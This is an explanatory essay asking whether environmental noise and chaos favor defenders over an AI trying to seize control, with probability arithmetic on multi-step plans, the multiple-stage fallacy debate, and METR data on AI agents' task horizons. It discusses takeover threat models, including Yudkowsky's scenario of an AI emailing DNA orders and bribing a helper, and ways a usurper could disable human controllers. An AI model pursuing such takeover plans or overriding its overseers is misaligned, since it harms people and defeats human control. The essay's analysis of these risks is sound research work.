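# Does environmental noise favor defenders of the status quo over would-be usurpers?

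## What does it mean to say that noise favors the defender?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, seizes control of the world's main institutions and resources from the people who now hold them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at almost all mental work, would take over and kill everyone. Some AI developers share part of this worry. In its review of the book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the newsletter Understanding AI quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really really badly".

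According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Some critics focus on the second question. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a very capable AI might want control, but argue that the world is too unpredictable for the AI to gain it.

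Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, gave a short version of the argument in 2026. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), an essay that sets out to rebut Ball, quotes the passage, in which he argues that taking over the world "involves too many steps" that require capital, contact with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and a way past procedures with human oversight built in. Ball's confidence rests on the combination of these obstacles. Strictly speaking, only the complex systems involve unpredictability, since someone already knows the hidden information.

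Environmental noise, or noise for short, consists of events that affect an outcome and that neither side can predict or control in time. These events may be truly random, or they may come from chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow until long-range prediction fails. Chaos can occur even in systems with fixed laws. A sudden storm over an airfield is noise, but the guards' rota is not, because the guards know it.

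A usurper is an agent or group, human or AI, that tries to take control from those who now hold it. A defender is anyone who benefits from who has control now and acts to keep it that way. Governments and large companies are the obvious defenders against an AI, though the Understanding AI review expects people to enlist other AI systems too. The default outcome is what happens if the usurper's attempt fails, which usually means control stays where it was. The wider debate also uses the phrase in a different sense. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it.

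### Why chaos breaks a long chain of causes

The clearest target for an argument from unpredictability is a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, retells the story in order to reject it. In the story, someone keeps an AI "in a box", where it can only talk to its keeper. The AI makes a remark that causes the keeper to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories (factories that build at the scale of molecules) that could kill everyone.

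To plan such a thing the AI would have to know, before making the remark, how every link in the chain would turn out. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, shows with a simple example why no amount of intelligence supplies that knowledge. Picture a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks on a flat table. Each disk has radius R, and the smallest gap between any two is L. Now take two possible paths of the ball that run side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved rim of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least d/R, measured as an angle in radians, and reflection doubles it. The paths then travel at least L before they meet another disk, by which time the distance between them has grown to at least

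(2L/R) × d.

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the factor 2L/R is 5. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N times its original size. Suppose the player places the ball to within the width of one atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters. Twelve bounces multiply that error by about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. A ball that should have struck the next disk in the middle may miss it.

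Better equipment hardly helps, because making the measurement five times as precise extends the prediction by only one bounce. Quantum mechanics also limits the prediction. Measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, so the prediction still fails after a similar number of bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with finer cameras and better machining might predict where the ball will be after eight bounces better than people can, but it would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

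Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, present this as a reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Such an intelligence would need exact knowledge, because in a chaotic system approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Heninger and Johnson say that weather, a familiar example, can be usefully simulated for only about ten days, after which a forecaster does better by using the historical averages for the place.

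The statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its exact course does not, though in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. People are probably partly like this. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons typically magnifies small errors on a timescale of less than a second, yet plenty of human behavior is regular enough to forecast. An AI could know that a curt greeting tends to annoy people, but not that this greeting will lead this listener to cancel a particular meeting three weeks later. The story requires the AI to work out a long series of such facts in advance, from inside the box.

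The story fails, but that settles little. AI Impacts says in a footnote that it found no written example of the story and relied on oral tradition, and that for many people nothing important depends on it. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives a much shorter nanofactory scenario. An AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that will make the corresponding proteins, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a first, crude nanofactory, which builds the more dangerous machinery. None of these steps requires the AI to predict how a stranger's mood will affect events across a city. The Understanding AI reviewer doubts the biology, arguing that living things are too complex to design without slow and error-prone experiments, but the pinball calculation alone gives no reason for that doubt.

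### The argument in five premises

A case against the shorter scenario therefore has to work for plans that never depend on exact long-range prediction. It runs like this:

1. Taking control requires many steps, and the attempt succeeds only if every step does. (A plan of this form is a conjunctive plan.)
2. Noise makes each step uncertain, even for a very capable usurper.
3. The chances multiply, so the whole plan is less likely to succeed than any single step in it.
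4. Defenders need no comparable plan. They need only keep existing structures running.
5. A failed attempt leaves the defenders in place.

Noise therefore hurts the usurper more than it hurts the defenders, so whoever is already in charge is safer when there is more of it.

Different critics supply different parts of this argument. Ball's passage contains the many steps and the unpredictable systems. The Understanding AI review comes close to premise 4 when it points out that chess players start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start at a massive material disadvantage to governments and corporations that do not want to give up power. But that point is about resources, and an incumbent with every material advantage may still struggle to keep things running.

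Premise 2 has drawn the most direct replies. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* grants Ball that no intelligence could perfectly predict a sufficiently chaotic system, but objects that this is the wrong test, since people reshape the world every day without perfect predictions. It argues that the danger begins when an AI handles complex systems better than people do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that a critic who relies on chaos has to show that every route to a takeover runs through some system the AI can't predict, avoid, or control. Control is sometimes easier than prediction. For example, a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when left alone, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

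These replies weaken premise 2 but do not refute it. A step can be uncertain even for an AI that is better than any human at carrying it out, and premise 3 requires only some uncertainty at each step. The result depends heavily on how much uncertainty there is and whether it lasts once the AI can react to events.

### Skill gaps and shared limits

People easily confuse the claim that noise favors the defender with the claim that noise narrows gaps in skill. AI Impacts explains skill gaps by comparing three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve, and the best machine has outplayed the best human since 1997. In pinball nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a superintelligent player would have to rely on quicker reactions or on keeping the ball away from the most chaotic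 parts of the table. The more the world resembles pinball, the less advantage greater intelligence gives. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes a similar argument about long-term strategy. AI Impacts judges that this argument implies a smaller gap between AI and people, but not one close to zero.

A narrower gap helps whichever side has less skill, regardless of who holds power at the start. That side is the defenders if the usurper is a superintelligence, but it is the usurpers if they are a few mediocre colonels plotting against a competent government.

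A separate claim is that limits on prediction apply equally to everyone. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses this claim to show that some arguments from chaos prove too much. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence is impossible because plans need predictions and chaotic systems, which are common, can't be predicted. The same reasoning would rule out humans, yet humans exist and accomplish a good deal. This is a fair reply to the view that chaos rules out effective action, but it leaves open who gains from noise, because the same limit can hurt one side more than the other. For example, a general and an officer plotting against him are equally bad at forecasting next month, but the plotter may need the forecast more.

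A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests a mechanism for such a difference. Controllers who watch a system closely and correct it quickly can cancel an intruder's push, even if they are much less intelligent than the intruder, unless the push reliably disables them. An intruder who loses contact with a chaotic system cannot keep it on the intended course. This gives premise 4 some physical basis, but the premise could fail if a usurper can disable the controllers or watch the system as closely as they do.

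### What noise does when it decides the contest

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, noise could still help the usurper. Which side it helps depends on who ends up in control when luck overrides skill, and only premise 5 addresses this.

Suppose that noise decides half of all contests for power, and that skill and resources decide the other half. Take a weak usurper who would win 10% of the time without noise. If noise acts as a fair coin, this usurper wins 5% of the time through skill (half of 10%) and 25% through luck (half of 50%), for a total of 30%. If noise restores the default outcome, the defender wins every contest that noise decides, so the usurper wins only 5% of the time.

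| Usurper's chance without noise | Noise acts as a fair coin | Noise restores the default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 80% | 65% | 40% |

Noise that acts like a fair coin triples the weak usurper's chances and somewhat reduces the strong one's. Noise that restores the default halves both. Either kind shrinks the gap between the two usurpers' chances from 70 percentage points to 35, but only noise that restores the default favors the defender against both.

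Real noise might fall anywhere between these cases. Let n be the share of contests that noise decides, p the usurper's chance without noise, and q the usurper's chance when noise decides. The overall chance of success is then

(1 − n)p + nq,

which differs from p by n(q − p). Noise hurts the usurper exactly when q is smaller than p. Say that noise leaves the defenders in charge four times out of five, so that q is 20%. With n still at one half, the strong usurper drops from 80% to 50%, but the weak one climbs from 10% to 15%.

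Someone who fears that a superintelligence would almost certainly win should therefore agree that noise helps the defenders, since even deciding the outcome by a fair coin would lower the AI's chances. A 65% chance of takeover would still be alarming, though. Someone who already thinks takeover is unlikely should expect more noise to make people safer only if premise 5 holds almost without exception.

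Premise 5 also assumes that people hold control when the attempt begins. If an AI already controlled the institutions that matter, it would be the defender. The people trying to remove it would need the conjunctive plan, and noise that restores the default outcome would keep the AI in power. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes a similar argument but puts the burden on the people building AI, who must get several things right on the "first critical try" because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again. Bad luck at that stage helps to create a usurper, although bad luck during a takeover helps to stop one. The two arguments are compatible because Yudkowsky's concerns building an AI with the right goals, while the argument from noise concerns what an AI with the wrong goals could then achieve.

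## How fast does a plan's chance of success fall as steps are added?

The third premise of the argument from noise, that the chances multiply, comes from a basic rule of probability. To find the chance that several things all happen, take the chance of the first, multiply it by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, then by the chance of the third given that the first two have, and so on:

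P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps succeeded.

If every step has the same conditional chance p of success, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table gives 0.5^(1/n), the chance each step needs for the whole plan to have a 50% chance of success.

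| Steps | 90% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | Needed per step for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99.3% |

A usurper who gets 99% of steps right will finish a fifty-step plan more often than not, while one who gets 90% right will almost certainly fail. When the chance ε of failing at a step is small, pⁿ is close to e^(−nε), where e is about 2.718. Ten steps with a 10% failure rate and a hundred steps with a 1% failure rate both have nε equal to 1, and both plans succeed a little more than a third of the time. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore allows about ten times as many steps for the same chance of success. The number of steps means little without the failure rate per step, which for AI agents is partly a matter of measurement.

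### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the same chance of success for every step is correct only if succeeding at one step doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the next. Suppose a government knows that someone is plotting against it, but not how capable the plotter is. The plotter is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 50% chance. The average is 74.5%, and raising that to the 20th power for a 20-step plan gives 0.3%.

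The strong usurper completes all 20 steps 82% of the time, and the weak one about once in a million attempts. The true chance is the average of the two, 41%. This is more than a hundred times the first answer, which assumed a 74.5% chance at every step, though neither usurper has that chance.

The product rule also gives 41% if the government updates its estimate of the usurper's strength after each success. The first step has a 74.5% chance. If it succeeds, the government should raise its probability that the usurper is strong from 50% to 66%, which makes the second step 82.6% likely. The third is then 89.0% likely, the fourth 93.4% and the tenth 98.9%. The mistake was to keep using 74.5% after a run of successes that a weak usurper would hardly ever achieve. When skill is fixed but unknown, multiplying the average chance by itself for each step never overstates the plan's chance of success,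 because the average of pⁿ is never smaller than the nth power of the average p.

Little of this uncertainty comes from noise. Learning that the usurper was strong would raise the government's estimate from 41% to 82% without changing how predictable the world is.

Noise itself can also make the steps' failures correlated. Take 20 steps that each succeed 96% of the time. If they fail independently, the plan succeeds 44% of the time. If one event, such as a regional blackout, causes every failure, all 20 steps succeed or fail together, and the plan succeeds 96% of the time. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail on the same attempt, the failures add up to 80% and the plan succeeds 20% of the time. For a given reliability per step, a usurper should therefore prefer rare disasters that stop every step to small accidents that each stop one.

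Success at one step may also make the next one harder, for instance by putting the defenders on their guard. If the chances at five steps are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the plan succeeds 15% of the time. Someone who measured only the first step and assumed the rest were like it would expect 59%. So the simple formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. A real takeover attempt could easily involve both a usurper of unknown skill and defenders who grow more alert.

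### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky goes further and advises against this style of estimate altogether. His main example is the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky wrote the post. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%.

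Yudkowsky concedes that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, but objects to the 50% figures for the last two stages. Silver should have estimated those by assuming that Trump had already passed the first four, but he was probably picturing Trump as he was in August 2015. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule make this mistake, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than experiencing one.

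Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's later encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage.

The remaining error Yudkowsky identifies is that people are reluctant to state high probabilities. The market price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the nomination at the convention. Beforehand, those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. People tend to choose probabilities closer to the middle of the scale, so a skeptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

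Suppose a step with a 90% chance of success is described as ten smaller steps. To be consistent, a forecaster must then give each smaller step about 99%. A forecaster who feels that such uncertain steps deserve no more than 95% each will put the whole at 60%, or at 36% if it is described as twenty steps, although its actual chance is still 90%. In the notation above, splitting a step ten ways should cut ε by a factor of ten, and this forecaster has not cut it that much.

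Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider reported. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* says that analysts had committed themselves to traditional signs of a strong candidate, such as fund-raising, and so found it hard to accept the polls. This diagnosis doesn't mention multiplication. It fits Yudkowsky's point about failing to update, but a forecaster who never divided the race into stages could have made the same mistake.

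Yudkowsky's post also called an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he replied that his original post had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He said he had also looked for other routes to success and found none that mattered. He added that he was not a motivated skeptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

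Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine a run of successes vividly enough, and calls this a reason to trust such predictions less. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post illustrates the difficulty. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen properly. If that happened, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later failures less likely too. Someone would have to account for this in about thirty separate estimates. Kaufman followed the rule, but the final estimate may still have been too low.

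Kaufman defends the general method by pointing to businesses that multiply the shares of people who get through each stage to estimate what share of visitors will become customers. The results are imperfect but much better than a single guess. Another commenter quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. These are good reasons not to call the method itself a fallacy. Business is an easy case, though, because a company can count how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next. Its figures are therefore conditional from the start, while no such counts exist for attempts to take over the world.

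### Does multiplying bias forecasts downwards?

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI offers a partial test. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later raised the figure to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, about the same premises. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Those multiply to about 0.2%, but the forecasters' median for all six premises being true was 1%.

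That fivefold gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. Some of it may be an artifact, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. In the same project, the forecasters also answered two simpler questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later date and looser definitions explain part of the increase, so this is only weak evidence that using more stages lowered the estimate, though it is better evidence than an anecdote about one election.

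Carlsmith accepts the concern but keeps the method. In a reply under the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many separate things it requires. He also mentions an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

Which outcome has to pass every stage may matter more than the number of stages. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, criticizes Carlsmith's report for focusing on how people might avoid catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six conditions an 80% chance. If catastrophe requires all six, its chance is 26%. If lasting safety requires all six, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's report as conjunctive, meaning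 that catastrophe requires every condition, and Nate Soares's work as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough. Soares had called the report's 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

### The quarrel over a 2.6% chance of doom

The dispute flared up again over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. Adelstein lists five things that could save humanity and gives each a chance of working if everything above it has failed:

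| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% |
| Better methods succeed where ordinary training fails | 70% |
| People see an AI attempt something terrible and shut it down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Adelstein regards even that as a dire risk. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), host Liron Shapira suggested that the chain was a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. In a comment on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the review, Shapira admitted failing to pin down during the debate what was wrong with the stages.

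In the reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Adelstein makes all three of the errors Yudkowsky describes. Adelstein had anticipated the charge and answered that each figure explicitly assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Harms thinks stating that assumption is not enough, and objects in particular to Adelstein's remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms says that someone using that method could split the next hundred years into single years, decide that a 99% chance of surviving AI feels about right for each, and conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse, which Adelstein estimates separately at 8%.

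The two 70% figures are the weakest part of the chain. If ordinary training failed to give an AI acceptable goals, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, so we should expect less from the better methods. Lowering the second 70% to 40% doubles the final answer to 5.2%. Adelstein could reply that the 70% already allows for this, and the arithmetic alone couldn't disprove it.

Harms also splits the stage in which people shut the AI down into five requirements: the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to band together to stop it, they have to win, and they then have to ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quotes Adelstein's remark that five stages at 80% each come to about one in three, and calls Adelstein's estimate of 60% "insanely overconfident". But the same five requirements at 90% each give 59%, almost exactly Adelstein's figure. Splitting the stage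 is useful because it makes the requirements visible, but it can't establish whether 80% or 90% is right.

Harms would prefer just two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine. With fewer stages, false modesty compounds less. Nearly everything the two writers disagree about would also fall in the second stage, including whether current training methods work, which Harms considers their hardest disagreement to resolve.

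A long list of claims need not produce a low probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) works through 11 claims that would each give a reason to reject AI doom, dismisses several as never plausible, and arrives at a 42% chance of doom. The 17.42% in the title comes from averaging that result with the much lower forecasts of superforecasters.

### Chains of events and chains of premises

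Dean Ball and Adelstein both argue from the number of steps, but Ball counts things the usurper has to do, such as raising capital, while Adelstein counts premises that have to be true for the case for doom to hold.

Noise, such as a storm or a chance meeting, can spoil any of the usurper's actions. It has much less effect on whether a premise such as "ordinary training will not give AI acceptable goals" is true, which depends mainly on how training works. A forecaster can be very unsure of such a premise even in a perfectly predictable world. In Adelstein's list, only the last stage and part of the fourth concern what happens when an AI attempts a takeover, and Adelstein gives the AI an 80% chance at the last stage. A reader could therefore accept the 2.6% and still think that noise offers almost no protection against an AI that tries to take over.

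Each primary in Silver's stages involved some luck, but Trump's appeal to Republican voters was much the same from one to the next, and the early results revealed it.

People on both sides of the argument from noise tend to confuse the two kinds of chain. Skeptics of AI takeover sometimes multiply the probability that anyone will build a dangerous AI by the probability that it could win, and treat the small product as a measure of how hard winning is. Their opponents reply that this is the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is a fair warning about careless forecasts but doesn't improve the chances of a usurper who actually has to perform twenty separate actions.

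To apply the product rule to a takeover, a critic needs to list the steps the usurper can't skip and estimate the chance that a usurper of stated ability will fail at each one after succeeding at those before it. Ball names kinds of obstacle but gives no such figures. The nanofactory scenario in *AGI Ruin* has about five steps, from getting internet access to building the dangerous machinery. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the plan would succeed 59% of the time. The Understanding AI reviewer's doubts about the biology imply that one step, getting the first crude factory to work, has a chance far below 90%. If that chance were 1%, the whole plan's chance would be at most 1%, however few steps it had.

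## Do AI agents fail at a steady rate as tasks get longer?

Since nobody can measure how often an AI fails at the steps of a takeover, the closest available evidence is how often AI agents fail at long computer tasks. AI agents are models that use tools to work through a task without human help. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR calculates each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the work.

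*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR times contractors with about five years' experience on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take these contractors two hours, though agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

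METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 15 minutes.

### A half-life for AI agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour one by doing eight hours' work twice? The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple answer based on the hazard rate. This is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given that nothing has failed so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, so that it is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. (The minutes are those a person would need.) An agent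 with horizon T then completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/T).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

High reliability therefore requires much shorter tasks. Under this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long as its horizon. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noisy data.

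If a task is a long chain of small subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, the product rule gives a constant hazard. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents fail in this way and are not very good at recovering from mistakes. Such evidence would support the argument from noise, because at a constant hazard a usurper with a horizon of one week's work would complete a ten-week plan about once in a thousand attempts.

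METR's human contractors already seemed not to fit a constant hazard. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would leave 0.4% of them succeeding, yet more than 20% did. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25% because he halves the chance at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The correct figure makes the discrepancy larger.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier errors, or that the graph might combine people of very different ability.

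### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the study of how long things survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

2^(−(t/T)^k).

The number k describes how the hazard rate changes as a task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is more than 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an aging machine. If k is less than 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first.

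Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. Each time the distance into the task doubles, the hazard drops by 24% if k is 0.6 and by 35% if k is 0.37.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
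| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with k at 0.6 succeeds about 65 times as often as the constant-hazard model predicts, and one with the human value of k succeeds about 200 times as often. Both agents do worse than the model predicts on short tasks, which is bad for a usurper whose plan has many short steps that must each be almost certain to work.

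In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since his own curve is a special case of the Weibull curve, which therefore always fits at least as well. He also noted that newer models had much the same k as older ones. They had improved by having a lower hazard at every point in a task.

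A later study also conflicts with a constant hazard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 METR tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only 21% of half-hour ones.

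### Mixed tasks and the role of luck

METR's curves compare success rates across tasks of different lengths, rather than tracking agents as they work through a task. A falling hazard in these curves therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard overall even if the hazard is constant within each task.

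Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. At the horizon, the agent succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, which averages to 50%. Now make every task ten times as long and keep each hazard constant. The agent succeeds at 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the easy tasks and practically none of the hard ones. The average is 5.4%, close to the 6% in the table. The same arithmetic applied to the strong and weak plotters.

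METR's tasks vary a lot in how hard they are for their length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would all have given the same result on only 3% of these tasks.

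Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks therefore came from lasting gaps in what it could do. We can learn little from them about environmental noise, and a test computer has little noise anyway. A usurper with similar gaps would fail every time at a plan that needed a skill it lacked, but might succeed nearly every time at a plan of the same length that didn't. Much of the fall in success on longer tasks may occur because they are more likely to require something the agent can't do. The fall would then be weak evidence for critics of the takeover argument who cite it as proof that the world is unpredictable. The agent's gaps would still protect the defenders, but only until a better model arrived.

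### How little the data say about very long tasks

Ord finds that METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. The task length an agent can complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

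The same problem affects tasks far beyond the horizon. If an agent's 80% limit is a quarter of its horizon, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, METR's curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + t/T), where t is the task's length and T is the horizon. At ten times the horizon, this is 9%, compared with 6% for a Weibull with k = 0.6. At a hundred times the horizon, METR's curve gives 1%, while the Weibull gives 1 in 59,000. An argument that relies on a takeover being far longer than anything AI can now do therefore depends largely on the choice of formula.

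Better data would be hard to get. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Long tasks are expensive to time. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR 2026). Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

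The trend over time is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### Long tasks in late 2026

METR's newer, harder tasks partly fill the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on work with checkable answers, and estimate that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

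At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If k is 0.6, an agent completes a task ten times as long as its horizon 6% of the time, and its successor twelve months later would complete the same task half the time. The difference between Ord's two models matters a good deal to a usurper who has to act now, but the doubling time matters more to one who can wait, or to a government deciding how long it can count on AI being unreliable.

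Results from ordinary work are less impressive. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, examined the research tasks its staff gave to its agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved coding for inference, the running of finished models.

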